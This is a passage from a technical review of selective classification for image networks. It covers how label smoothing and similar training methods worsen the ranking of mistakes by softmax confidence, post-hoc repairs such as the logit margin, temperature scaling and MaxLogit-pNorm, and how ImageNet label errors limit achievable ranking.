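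Xia and colleagues nevertheless say that smoothing makes networks overconfident. The two findings are compatible because "overconfident" has two meanings. In calibration research, an overconfident network reports probabilities higher than its accuracy. Xia and colleagues call a prediction overconfident when it ranks too high compared with other predictions, whatever its probability.

A network can easily be underconfident in the first sense and overconfident in the second. For example, it might assign 85% confidence to a group of images it classifies correctly 99% of the time, and 88% to a group it classifies correctly 92% of the time. Both probabilities are too low, but the second group ranks above the first when it should rank below.

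Label smoothing can both lower a network's confidence and worsen its ranking. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the smoothed target never exceeds 0.9001, so a network that fits its targets will rarely produce a probability of 0.999. Lower probabilities would not harm the ranking if the images stayed in the same order. Low confidence is therefore better seen as a sign that a recipe used soft targets than as the direct cause of the bad ranking.

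Cattelan and Silva describe one way low confidence could distort the ranking. A network may give too much probability to classes that have no real chance of being right. For EfficientNet-B3, the 901 classes ranked 100th or lower together had about twice the softmax probability of the second-ranked class. The MSP then depends heavily on how much probability goes to these unlikely classes, which is a poor indicator of whether the first class or the second is correct. Label smoothing trains networks to spread probability this way, because its targets give those 901 classes a total of 0.09 on every image. Cattelan and Silva suggested label smoothing and mixup as possible causes but did not train networks to test either.

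### Mixup, focal loss and other calibration methods

The damage from smoothing had already turned up in a wider comparison. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether training methods known to improve calibration also help to detect mistakes. They found that most were useless or harmful. Besides label smoothing, they tried:

- **Mixup**, which trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels. A blend of 70% dog and 30% cat has a target of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat.
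- **Focal loss**, which keeps the ordinary labels but multiplies each image's loss by $(1-p)^3$, where $p$ is the network's probability for the label. An image with $p = 0.9$ gets a weight of 0.001, while one with $p = 0.3$ gets 0.343.
- **CS-KD**, a form of self-distillation that penalises a network for making different predictions on two images of the same class.

| Training | CIFAR-10, AURC | CIFAR-10, AUROC | Tiny-ImageNet, AUROC | ImageNet, AUROC |
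|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0099 | 0.908 | 0.862 | 0.865 |
| Mixup | 0.0151 | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.863 |
| Label smoothing | 0.0245 | 0.819 | 0.837 | 0.857 |
| Focal loss | 0.0107 | 0.907 | 0.851 | 0.849 |
| CS-KD | 0.0180 | 0.859 | 0.830 | not reported |

The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-110 and the others are ResNet-50s. Zhu and colleagues give the figures for the two larger datasets in the paper's supplement. (Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.)

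On CIFAR-10, smoothing more than doubled AURC even though the network was no less accurate. The reported AURC and E-AURC values imply error rates of about 6.3% for plain training, 5.8% for mixup and 6.2% for smoothing, so the whole increase in AURC came from worse ranking.

Zhu and colleagues also measured the share of mistakes accepted at a lenient threshold, one that accepts 95% of the correct answers. On CIFAR-10, that share was 45.0% with plain training, 44.8% with smoothing and 41.2% with mixup. By this measure smoothing does no harm and mixup helps, but both made AUROC much worse. The damage must therefore be at stricter thresholds, among the more confident predictions. Xia and colleagues' curves show the same pattern, which helps explain why the loss of AUROC on ImageNet looks so small. AUROC weights every misordered pair equally, whereas a user who needs 99% accuracy depends on the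 few thousand most confident predictions.

The results for mixup are less settled. It did clear harm on CIFAR-10 but hardly any on ImageNet, and even on CIFAR-10 it left AURC unchanged for an EfficientNet. Zhu and colleagues used a mild version, in which most blends consist almost entirely of one image, so stronger blending might do more damage. Xia and colleagues suggest that their gradient analysis could extend to mixup but leave that to future work.

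Focal loss had the lowest AUROC of the methods in the ImageNet comparison, even though it doesn't soften the labels. Like label smoothing, it weakens the pressure during training to raise confidence on images that the network already gets right. This lowers average confidence, which often improves calibration, but the ranking improves only if confidence falls more on mistakes than on correct answers.

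The ranking can also get worse without any of these methods. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on several datasets and architectures, a network's ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones can overfit during training. A developer who watches only accuracy would have no reason to stop training when that happens.

### How much of the survey results smoothing explains

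Xia and colleagues suggest that label smoothing is one cause of the bad rankings in the two surveys of public networks. They looked up training code for a number of examples and found smoothing in the recipes for EfficientNet, EfficientNet-V2, DeiT, ConvNeXt, both versions of the Swin transformer and various torchvision networks. We can compare some of these families with two older ones that are not on the list, using Cattelan and Silva's NAURC values for the MSP:

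| Family | Networks | Smoothing found | NAURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 8 | Yes | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 4 | Yes | 0.23 to 0.44 |
| ConvNeXt | 4 | Yes | 0.29 to 0.30 |
| Swin, both versions | 6 | Yes | 0.22 to 0.28 |
| VGG | 8 | Not listed | 0.18 to 0.19 |
| DenseNet | 4 | Not listed | 0.19 |

The separation is clean, but the list is limited evidence. Xia and colleagues didn't check every training recipe, so they don't say how many of the badly ranking networks used smoothing. They also don't count the networks that used it and still rank well, which would matter just as much. The families on the list are newer than VGG and DenseNet and differ from them in many other ways. A network can also have a mediocre NAURC without smoothing. AlexNet scores 0.22, and it dates from 2012, four years before the paper that introduced label smoothing.

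The MnasNets, a family of small networks for mobile phones, offer a better hint that training recipes matter. Torchvision's four versions differ in width, and from narrowest to widest their NAURCs are 0.22, 0.31, 0.18 and 0.33. Width alone is unlikely to make NAURC rise and fall like this, but a change of recipe between versions could.

Smoothing probably doesn't fully explain the worst cases. In Zhu and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, smoothing at half the usual strength lowered AUROC by 0.008, while EfficientNet-V2-XL's AUROC is 0.093 below VGG16's. Stronger smoothing on a different architecture could do more damage, but the gap is more than ten times as large, so other causes could also contribute. Many training recipes, including EfficientNet-V2's, also use mixup or a variant of it. The experiments above changed one ingredient at a time, so they can't show whether the harms add up.

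### Why distillation might help when smoothing hurts

Distillation also trains on soft targets, yet it almost always improved the ranking in Galil and colleagues' survey. This suggests that soft targets are not harmful in themselves.

The likely difference is that a teacher's targets vary from image to image. Label smoothing gives the labelled class a target of 0.9001 whether the photograph is clear or blurred. A teacher might give it 0.97 on the clear photograph and 0.55 on the blurred one, which trains the student to be less confident on the harder image.

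The gradient analysis can be extended to this case. Suppose that the target combines the label, with weight $1-w$, and the teacher's probability $s_k$, with weight $w$. Compared with plain training, the extra gradient on the largest logit is then

$$w\,(q - s)$$

where $q$ is the true probability that the prediction is right and $s$ is the teacher's probability for the same class. A uniform teacher, with $s = 1/K$, gives back the formula for label smoothing. If the teacher's probabilities are accurate, the extra gradient is zero, and the good predictions no longer get the stronger downward push.

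The results for CS-KD fit this explanation. CS-KD trains a network to make similar predictions on all images of a class, which tends to erase the difference between easy and hard ones. It had the lowest AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet. But the explanation doesn't easily account for Galil and colleagues' finding that students improved even when their teachers were much worse at ranking. Such a teacher might still supply more information about difficulty than a single label does. Testing this would require training the same student twice, once with the teacher's real targets and once with those targets shuffled among images of the same class.

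### Why some vision transformers rank well

Label smoothing might also help explain why only three of the seven vision-transformer training regimes in Galil and colleagues' survey produce excellent rankings. Their table lists some of the best-ranking transformers as trained with smoothing, which would be evidence against this explanation. But Xia and colleagues checked the original papers and code for those transformers and found no sign that their developers had used it. They did find it in the code for DeiT, one of the regimes with weaker rankings. If they are right, smoothing is a candidate explanation, along with warm-up, dropout and CutMix.

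Cattelan and Silva report results for two versions of ViT-B/32 that were trained differently. Torchvision's version is 76.0% accurate and has a NAURC of 0.228. ViT-B/32-SAM is less accurate, at 73.7%, but has a better NAURC, 0.169. The difference in ranking is large enough to give it the lower AURC as well, 0.076 against 0.079. The architecture is the same, so the difference must come from the training, but the two recipes differ in too many settings to attribute it to any one of them.

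The SAM optimiser is itself a plausible candidate. It looks for flat minima, weight settings where small changes barely affect the loss. Zhu and colleagues argue that flat minima should improve the ranking, because an answer that stays correct when the weights change needs a wide margin over the alternatives. They combined SAM with averaging the weights from several points in training. On Tiny-ImageNet, this raised a ResNet-50's AUROC from 0.862 to 0.877, but a ResNet-18's by only 0.004.

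However, SAM can't fully explain the transformers' results, since networks trained with the original ViT regime or Steiner and colleagues' regime rank very well without it. SAM also doesn't protect a network from label smoothing. Xia and colleagues trained all their ViT-S/16 networks with SAM, and the ones trained with label smoothing still accepted two to four times as many mistakes as the others in the test with sketches.

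Those runs also bear on batch size, the explanation Galil and colleagues were left with. The ViT-S/16 networks all used batches of 2,048 images, the same as the weaker DeiT3 regimes, and a warm-up of 15 epochs, longer than in any DeiT regime. The unsmoothed network still made the fewest confident mistakes of all eight networks in the sketch test. Evidently, a vision transformer can keep most of its mistakes out of its most confident predictions without being trained in batches of 4,096.

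## Repairing the confidence score after training

A selective classifier can compute its confidence score from the logits without using the MSP, and this leaves the predicted class unchanged. A developer who has downloaded a network whose confidence score ranks its predictions poorly can therefore repair the score without retraining the network. Researchers call such repairs post-hoc methods. Most of them need only the network's logits and some labelled images that the network has not trained on.

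Post-hoc methods are also easier to evaluate than training methods. The network makes the same mistakes before and after the repair, so any change in its AURC must come from the ranking.

### Three ways to replace the score

The simplest replacement is the logit margin, the largest logit minus the second largest. It does not use the other 998 logits of an ImageNet network and needs no tuning.

Temperature scaling keeps the MSP but first divides all the logits by one constant $T$, the temperature:

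$$\text{MSP}_T = \frac{\exp(z_{\max}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

A temperature below 1 spreads the logits apart and raises the MSP, and a temperature above 1 lowers it. Temperature scaling comes from calibration research, where developers pick the temperature that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out images. Cattelan and Silva also tried picking the temperature that gives the lowest AURC, which tunes it directly for the ranking of errors.

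Their own proposal, MaxLogit-pNorm, drops the softmax altogether:

1. Centre the logits, by subtracting their average from each of them. Call the results $\tilde z_k$.
2. Compute the p-norm of the centred logits, a measure of their overall size.
3. Divide the largest centred logit by this norm.

$$g(x) = \frac{\max_k \tilde z_k}{\left(\sum_k |\tilde z_k|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The developer chooses $p$ by grid search, trying a list of values on held-out images and keeping the one with the lowest AURC. After that, $p$ is the same for every image but the norm varies, so the method acts a little like a temperature that adapts to each image.

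### An example with 1,000 classes

Suppose that a network produces two large logits for each of two images, and that all its other logits are 0.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two largest logits | 6 and 2 | 8 and 7.2 |
| MSP | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Logit margin | 4 | 0.8 |
| MSP at temperature 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| MaxLogit-pNorm with $p=5$ | 0.999 | 0.911 |

The plain MSP ranks image 2 first, and the other three scores rank image 1 first. The predicted class is far ahead of every other class on image 1 but only narrowly ahead of the runner-up on image 2.

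Image 1 has a low MSP because 998 of its logits are 0. In the softmax, each of these contributes $e^0 = 1$, so together they contribute 998, while the top logit contributes only $e^6 \approx 403$. The 998 classes take 71% of the probability, though each has less than 0.1%. On image 2, the top logit contributes $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$, which leaves the small logits with 19%. The second-ranked class has 25%.

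At a temperature of 0.5, image 1's top logit becomes 12, and its exponential is about 163,000. The exponentials of the zero logits still total 998, so their share of the probability drops to 0.6%. Image 2's runner-up keeps 17% because its logit has grown along with the top one.

MaxLogit-pNorm gets rid of the small logits by a different route. We can rewrite it as

$$g(x) = \left(1 + \sum_{k \ne \text{top}} \left(\frac{|\tilde z_k|}{\tilde z_{\max}}\right)^{p}\right)^{-1/p}$$

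With $p = 5$, a logit one tenth as large as the top one adds 0.00001 to the sum, so 998 such logits would add about 0.01. Image 2's runner-up is 90% as large as the top logit and adds 0.59 on its own.

The right order for these two images depends on the network, so a developer has to check it on labelled images. If the network tends to be correct whenever its top logit is high, even when the second-highest is close, then image 2 should rank first and the repair makes the ranking worse.

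### Why temperature can change the order

It may seem odd that dividing everything by a constant can reorder predictions. Dividing the MSPs themselves by a constant would not. But temperature scaling divides the logits, before the softmax, and the effect is easier to see if we write the MSP in terms of the gaps between the top logit and the others:

$$\text{MSP}_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ne \text{top}} \exp\bigl(-(z_{\max} - z_k)/T\bigr)}$$

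With two classes, the sum has only one term. A larger gap then means a higher MSP at every temperature, so changing the temperature can't reorder the images.

With many classes, an image can have a low MSP because it has one close rival class or hundreds of distant ones. Lowering the temperature shrinks the terms for distant rivals much faster than those for close ones. In the example, the two images switch order at a temperature of about 0.76.

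*Knowing When to Answer* (2026), which covers systems that answer questions about sound and video, dismisses temperature scaling for selective prediction, arguing that it preserves the ranking. Temperature scaling does preserve the ranking with two classes, but not in general.

As $T$ approaches zero, only the runner-up class matters, and the ranking approaches that of the logit margin. As $T$ grows very large, each term in the formula becomes roughly $1 - (z_{\max} - z_k)/T$, so all the gaps count equally and the ranking approaches that of the largest centred logit. The plain MSP, at $T = 1$, lies between these two extremes.

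### Results for 84 networks

Cattelan and Silva tested more than 20 tunable methods on the 84 networks from their survey. For each of their ten test sets of 45,000 images, they tuned the methods on the other 5,000 validation images. The table gives NAURC for two networks, the one that ranked its mistakes worst and a much older one that already ranked them well. The last column gives the average over all 84.

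| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 | 0 |
| Largest raw logit | 0.770 | 0.338 | 0 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.055 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 | 0.037 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| MaxLogit-pNorm | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.069 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, MaxLogit-pNorm cuts NAURC by 62%. By the earlier decomposition, the network's AURC falls from 0.070 to about 0.033. So the network already contained most of the information needed to rank its mistakes, but the MSP did not capture it. The logit margin, which needs no tuning, achieves about nine tenths of the improvement.

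VGG16 gains nothing. The best any method managed was to match the MSP, and both the logit margin and MaxLogit-pNorm made the ranking slightly worse. (Cattelan and Silva consider differences below 0.003 too small to see on a risk-coverage curve.)

The two networks respond differently to temperature. EfficientNet-V2-XL improves from the largest raw logit (0.770) to the MSP (0.440) to the logit margin (0.194), which roughly corresponds to lowering the temperature from very high to very low. VGG16 does best in between, with the ordinary softmax. The largest raw logit only approximates the high-temperature end because it is not centred.

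The choice of function applied at the end makes little difference once the logits have been adjusted. Besides the MSP, Cattelan and Silva tried the difference between the two largest probabilities, the entropy of the probabilities, and a measure based on their squares. With the raw logits of EfficientNet-V2-XL, the NAURC of these scores ranged from 0.382 to 0.597. Tuning the temperature for AURC brought them all to between 0.194 and 0.196, and p-norm scaling brought them all to 0.172 or 0.173.

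#### How to read the average gain

The average gain makes a method look better than an ordinary average would, because it counts only improvements. If a method doesn't improve a network's NAURC by more than 0.01, Cattelan and Silva assume that the user would fall back on the MSP, and they record a gain of zero. For example, the largest raw logit nearly doubles the NAURC of both networks in the table, yet its average gain is 0.

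The fallback to the MSP is a reasonable assumption for a developer with held-out images, since she can compare the two scores before adopting the new one. For someone who applies a repair without checking it, the average is too optimistic. This matters most for the logit margin, because its appeal is that it needs no tuning images, and without images the user can't tell whether her model will respond to the repair like VGG16 or like EfficientNet-V2-XL.

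MaxLogit-pNorm gave considerable gains for 58 of the 84 networks (69%). If those 58 account for all of the average gain across the 84, their own mean gain is about 0.10. The 84 networks are not a random sample, so the 69% is weak evidence of how often the method would give considerable gains for networks in general.

#### How many images the tuning needs

MaxLogit-pNorm needed fewer than 500 labelled images, or fewer than one for every two classes, to come close to its best performance on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it needed fewer than 100. It needed less data than the other best methods.

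A few hundred images can be enough to choose $p$, even though they give only a rough estimate of AURC, because the developer only needs to find which value of $p$ makes AURC lowest. She compares all the values on the same images with the same mistakes, so much of the sampling error cancels. Choosing only one number also limits overfitting.

The images should be ones the network was not trained on. A network usually misclassifies few of its training images, and its logits on them may be quite different from its logits on new images.

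### When ordinary temperature scaling helps

Galil and colleagues tested the standard form of temperature scaling, tuned for likelihood, on all 523 networks in their survey, and it improved AUROC for most of them. To their knowledge, nobody had previously reported that it could help selective prediction.

Networks with a fitted temperature below 1 tended to improve, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. This fits the role of the small logits, which influence the MSP less when the temperature is below 1 and more when it is above 1.

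Tuning the temperature for likelihood gives a value below 1 when a network's probabilities are too low, as with EfficientNet-V2-XL, so calibrating an underconfident network also repairs its confidence score. Overconfident networks get a temperature above 1, which may help their calibration but worsens their ranking of errors.

Even when likelihood tuning moves the temperature in the right direction, it usually stops too early. It took EfficientNet-V2-XL from 0.440 to only 0.351, while tuning the temperature for AURC took it to 0.196. The likelihood depends on the probability of the correct class on every image, so it falls sharply when the network is extremely confident in a mistake. A temperature low enough to make the small logits negligible would also make the network that confident in some of its mistakes. AURC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so tuning for it can use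 a much lower temperature.

This difference affects conclusions about architectures. Galil and colleagues used the weaker repair, temperature scaling, and found that the families kept roughly the same order. The worst networks closed most of their gap to the mediocre ones, but the successful vision transformers stayed ahead of everything else. The stronger repair closes much more of the gap between networks.

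### Does the trade-off disappear?

Cattelan and Silva conclude that the possible trade-off suggested by the surveys, between a network's accuracy and how well it ranks its mistakes, is only apparent. After they applied MaxLogit-pNorm, or the MSP where it was no worse, networks with similar accuracy had similar NAURCs. The rank correlation between AURC and accuracy was then, in their words, "extremely close to 1" (in absolute value, since a more accurate network has a lower AURC). They report the same conclusion for coverage at a target accuracy of 98%.

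The two networks that made the trade-off famous, ViT-B/32-SAM and EfficientNet-V2-XL, show the effect of repairing the confidence score. After the repair, EfficientNet-V2-XL has an AURC of 0.033. No confidence score could make ViT-B/32-SAM match that, because even perfect ranking would give an AURC of 0.038 at its error rate.

The correlation with AURC is the weakest part of the argument, however. AURC depends heavily on accuracy, however well a network ranks its errors, and the 84 networks range from AlexNet to large vision transformers. Across such a wide range of accuracy, moderate differences in ranking would barely weaken the correlation, but they could still matter to someone choosing between two good networks. At 85% accuracy, lowering NAURC from 0.20 to 0.15 reduces AURC by about as much as raising accuracy by two points.

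The convergence of the NAURCs is better evidence because NAURC removes most of the effect of accuracy. For practical purposes, the coverage result is better still, because it concerns the strict targets that EfficientNet-V2-XL originally failed to meet. Together, these results make a good case that the large failures in the surveys came from the MSP rather than from the networks' inability to distinguish hard images from easy ones.

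Among the repaired networks, the more accurate ones tend to have lower NAURCs. Cattelan and Silva read this as a sign that better classifiers are also better at predicting their own failures. If so, accuracy and the ranking of errors improve together once the confidence score is repaired.

### Two explanations for why normalisation works

Cattelan and Silva's explanation is that, as with EfficientNet-B3, the total probability assigned to the many unlikely classes, which have small logits, is mostly noise. A low temperature or a suitable $p$ removes that noise, so the score depends on the few classes that are real candidates.

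Xia and colleagues start instead from label smoothing, which lowers the top logit more when the prediction is likely to be right. In their smoothed networks, wrong predictions therefore had larger top logits than correct ones with the same MSP. They argue that logit normalisation uses this difference by lowering the confidence score when the top logit is high for its MSP.

Their argument depends on a short theorem. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but changes the ratio of the largest logit to the p-norm. If all the logits are positive and at least two differ, adding a positive constant lowers the ratio. So among images with identical softmax outputs, the one with the higher top logit gets the lower normalised score.

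The theorem doesn't quite describe the method as people use it. Centred logits add up to zero, so they can't all be positive, and centring removes any constant that we add to all of them. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail. They found that, in practice, the large positive logits dominate both scores and the same behaviour appears. Another pair of images with 1,000 classes shows how this can happen, again with all other logits at 0:

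| | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two largest logits | 12 and 10 | 14 and 12 |
| MSP | 0.876 | 0.880 |
| Logit margin | 2 | 2 |
| MaxLogit-pNorm with $p=5$ | 0.935 | 0.927 |

Only the two largest logits have increased. The MSP barely changes and the margin stays the same, but the normalised score falls because 12 is proportionally closer to 14 than 10 is to 12.

#### What the experiments support

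The best evidence for the second explanation comes from Xia and colleagues, who compared networks that differed only in smoothing. Normalisation greatly improved the smoothed networks but did little for the plain ones, whose top logits were almost the same for right and wrong answers at the same MSP. In the street-scene network, normalisation likewise made the smoothed version much less confident about the pavement it had mislabelled as road, but barely affected the plain version.

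This comparison is cleaner than the 84 public networks allow, and it would explain the failure on VGG16 if that network's developers trained it without smoothing. A developer can also keep the small gain in accuracy from label smoothing and recover the ranking afterwards, which makes the repair more attractive. Xia and colleagues strongly recommend normalisation for anyone using a smoothed network for selective classification.

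The two explanations overlap, because an image with a high top logit for its MSP can also be one with close rivals instead of a long tail. Suppose that the small logits stay near zero, and that two images have the same MSP but different top logits. The small logits then take less probability from the image with the higher top logit, so close rivals must take more. For example, an image with a top logit of 8 and three other logits of 7.67 has an MSP of 0.29, the same as image 1. At temperature 0.5, its MSP is only 0.39, compared with 0.99 for image 1, so the lower temperature penalises it relative to image 1.

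Normalisation can separate images 3 and 4, but removing the small logits can't, because the two images have the same margin and practically the same MSP at any low temperature. The results for the 84 networks give a rough idea of how much the extra information used by normalisation helps. Tuning the temperature for AURC achieves about five sixths of the average gain of MaxLogit-pNorm (0.058 of 0.069), and nine tenths of the gain for EfficientNet-V2-XL. Most of the repair therefore seems to come from suppressing the small logits, whether or not label smoothing caused the problem.

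Neither explanation is complete. The networks that Cattelan and Silva could improve were mainly the less confident ones. Xia and colleagues note that this points towards label smoothing, but they still call a full explanation elusive, and nobody has established how many of the 58 improvable networks used smoothing.

#### What normalisation throws away

Normalisation removes the effect of the overall size of an image's logits. If we multiply all of them by five, the largest centred logit and the norm both grow fivefold, so the score stays the same. This protects against the distortion in the earlier example with photographs A and B, where multiplying B's logits by five moved a mistake above a correct answer in the confidence ranking.

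The protection can also remove a correct ranking. Photograph A had logits of 5, 3 and 1, and photograph B, before the distortion, had 2, 1.5 and 1. The MSP correctly gave A more confidence. After centring, A has 2, 0 and −2, and B has 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which are a quarter of A's values. With $p = 5$ both get a score of 0.87, so the score no longer ranks A above B.

The size of the logits is useful information in a network whose logits grow when the evidence is strong. This may be why MaxLogit-pNorm does slightly worse than the MSP on VGG16, and it is a good reason to keep the fallback.

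### Calibration remains a separate job

A repaired score can rank predictions very well without being a usable probability. MaxLogit-pNorm scores never exceed 1, so they look like probabilities, but they depend on the choice of $p$. Image 2 scores 0.911 with $p = 5$ and 0.971 with $p = 10$. The image and the network are the same in both cases, so neither number can be read as the chance that the prediction is right.

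Temperature scaling produces probabilities, but the best temperature for ranking is generally not the best one for likelihood. On the tuning images, the AURC-tuned temperature cannot give a better likelihood than the likelihood-tuned one, which was chosen to maximize it. The two temperatures must be far apart for a network like EfficientNet-V2-XL, where they give very different rankings.

Galil and colleagues found that tuning the temperature for likelihood made ECE worse for some networks, because likelihood and ECE measure different things. They also found that networks whose AUROC improved did not reliably improve in ECE. A temperature below 1 was a good sign that AUROC would improve, but not that ECE would.

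A developer who needs both good ranking and calibrated confidence can first pick the score that best ranks correct answers above errors, then use held-out images to fit an increasing curve from that score to the observed share of correct answers. An increasing curve keeps the images in the same order, so calibration doesn't undo the improvement in ranking.

### Newer scores

*Know When to Abstain* gives the logit margin a theoretical basis. It treats the decision to answer as a hypothesis test of whether the prediction is right or wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test applies a threshold to a ratio: the likelihood of the input if the prediction is right, divided by its likelihood if the prediction is wrong. This ratio rises with the probability of being right, so it gives the same ideal ranking as Chow's rule. The paper interprets both the MSP and the logit margin as approximations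 to the ratio.

In its experiments, the logit margin generally did better than the MSP, which supports the earlier results on newer models. But it compared the margin with the MSP at a temperature of 1 and did not examine the effect of calibration. In Cattelan and Silva's study, most of the margin's advantage came from a poor choice of temperature for the MSP. With the temperature tuned for AURC, the MSP had a slightly higher average gain than the margin, 0.058 against 0.055.

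*Knowing When to Answer* trains a model to correct the MSP's ranking errors instead of replacing the MSP. A learned correction can use more than one parameter, but it requires estimating more from the held-out data than tuning a single $p$ does. Cattelan and Silva leave open whether more complex post-hoc methods could beat theirs, even with unlimited tuning data.

Shin and Kim object to any score computed the way the MSP is, from the logits alone. A network first turns an image into a list of internal features, and a final linear layer turns those into logits. In their view, the MSP loses the geometry of the features, such as how far an image lies from typical examples of its class. The objection also applies to the logit margin and MaxLogit-pNorm, since both are computed from the logits.

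For some networks, though, the logits lose little of the information in the features. ViT-B/16 has 768 features and 1,000 logits, so the logits generally determine the features completely. There, the formula loses information when it reduces the 1,000 logits to one confidence score, and a formula with a single adjustable constant can recover only part of it.

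## What still separates a repaired classifier from perfect ranking

Repair brings most ImageNet networks to a similar level of ranking, but that level is well short of perfect. EfficientNet-V2-XL still had a NAURC of 0.169 after Cattelan and Silva replaced its confidence score. VGG16, which they couldn't improve, stayed at 0.184, and ViT-L/16-384 had 0.147 before any repair. More accurate networks tend to have a lower NAURC after repair, so part of the remaining gap seems to depend on the classifier itself and on the images, which no new formula for the confidence score can change.

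### Why no score can reach zero

A NAURC of 0 requires every mistake to rank below every correct answer, and only someone who already had the labels could arrange that. A confidence score is computed from only the image and the network, so the best possible score orders images by the true probability that the network's answer is right, as in Chow's rule.

Even this ideal score can have a NAURC well above 0. Suppose that 80% of the images are clear and the network has a 98% chance of being right on each, while the other 20% are ambiguous and it has a 50% chance on each. The ideal score ranks all the clear images first, but it cannot separate mistakes from correct answers within either group. Selective risk is therefore 2% up to a coverage of 80%, then rises to 11.6% at full coverage. The AURC is 0.030, compared with 0.007 for perfect ranking and 0.116 for random ranking, which gives a NAURC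 of 0.21. A NAURC of about 0.2 could therefore come from a mediocre confidence score or from one that is already as good as possible.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels on ImageNet

ImageNet has many images of the second kind. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026), seven trained annotators relabeled the validation set, marking every object that stood out at first viewing. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 classes.

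One photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a snake that a non-expert can barely tell from the viper. The annotators identified the snake by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. When an image shows several objects, the original label usually depends on the search query that found the image. Neither the photographer's location nor the search query is in the pixels, so no confidence score can take them into account.

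Estimates of the share of wrong labels vary. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites an earlier figure of 5.83%, from a study in which crowdsourced workers reviewed only the labels that an algorithm had flagged. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counts 11.1% using the annotations by Volkov and colleagues and 15.7% using the older ReaL relabelling. These two sets of annotations agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, so many cases are a matter of judgement.

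Guo also measured how wrong labels are concentrated among the images that networks get "wrong":

| Images | Share of the validation set | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| Missed by one ResNet-50 | about 25% | 28% |
| Missed by all 66 networks trained on ImageNet labels | 3.8% | 61% |

In the last group, another 26% of images are correctly labelled but show several labelled objects. Only 11% are correctly labelled images of a single object for which none of the 66 networks predicts a class that is present.

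The ResNet-50 figures also imply that networks reproduce some of the annotators' errors. About 7% of all images have a wrong label and count as mistakes for the ResNet-50. The other wrongly labeled images, about 4% of the total, count as correct because the network gives the same wrong answer. New labels would therefore remove some mistakes and add others. This may be why Volkov and colleagues found that the accuracy of supervised networks rose by at most 1.2 points on the new labels, even though the new scoring accepts any valid label.

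#### How much label errors could add to NAURC

Comparing AURC or NAURC on the old and the corrected labels would show directly how much label errors matter, but such a comparison seems to be missing from the literature. A simple model gives an idea of the possible size. Let $a$ be a network's accuracy on the original labels, and let $x$ be the share of images where its answer is right but the label is wrong. Suppose that the network is as confident on these images as on its other correct answers, and that it ranks all its real mistakes last. Selective risk is then flat until the real mistakes begin, and the NAURC works out as

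$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\ln(1 + x/a)}{\ln(1/a)}$$

| Accuracy | $x$ = 1% of images | $x$ = 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 85% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Label errors on 2% of the images could thus explain most of the remaining gap between a good network and perfect ranking. For ViT-L/16-384, which is 87.1% accurate, the formula gives an NAURC of 0.16, slightly more than the network's actual value. The 2% figure is plausible, since the mislabelled images that all 66 of Guo's networks misclassify make up 2.3% of the validation set.

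The assumption about confidence is the weak point. If networks have low confidence in their predictions for mislabelled images, those images rank low and do little harm. Guo found that the networks put very little probability on the recorded label of these images, but they could be putting most of it on another class or spreading it over many classes. Putting most of it on one class would rank the images high, where they do more harm, while spreading it would rank them low.

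The table also suggests a limit to the trend Cattelan and Silva found. The same label errors add more to NAURC when the network makes fewer mistakes of its own. If accuracy on the original labels kept rising, NAURC would eventually stop falling, unless the networks also learned to reproduce the wrong labels.

### Splitting the gap in two

Rabanser and Papernot measure the shortfall at each coverage. Their selective classification gap is the accuracy on the answered inputs under perfect ranking minus the classifier's actual accuracy on the inputs it answers. The area under the gap is the E-AURC.

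The ideal score from Chow's rule splits the gap exactly:

$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{(\text{perfect} - \text{ideal})}_{\text{out of reach of any score}} + \underbrace{(\text{ideal} - \text{actual})}_{\text{ranking error}}$$

Here "ideal" means the accuracy at the same coverage when images are ranked by their true chance of a correct answer. In the example with clear and ambiguous images, at 80% coverage, perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy and the ideal score gives 98%. Suppose a real confidence score accepts 75 clear images and 5 ambiguous ones out of every 100 images. Its accuracy is then 95%, five points below perfect ranking. No score could recover two of those points, and the other three are due to ranking error.

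Changing the confidence score can reduce only the part of the gap that comes from ranking error. To reduce the rest, a developer needs a better classifier or better labels. On ImageNet nobody can measure the two parts separately, because that requires knowing the true chance of a correct answer for each image.

### A budget with five parts

Rabanser and Papernot go further and bound the gap by a sum of five terms, each with its own remedies:

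| Part | What it measures | Remedies they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | The error rate of the best possible classifier on the accepted inputs | Repeated labels, removing label errors |
| Model limits | How far the actual classifier falls short of that best one | Larger networks, distillation |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by accepting other inputs than the ideal score would | Ensembles, scores that use internal features |
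| Sampling | Chance variation in a finite test set | More labelled data |
| Training and shift | Incomplete optimisation, and test inputs unlike the training data | Better training schedules, adapting to the new data |

#### A correction to the model-limits term

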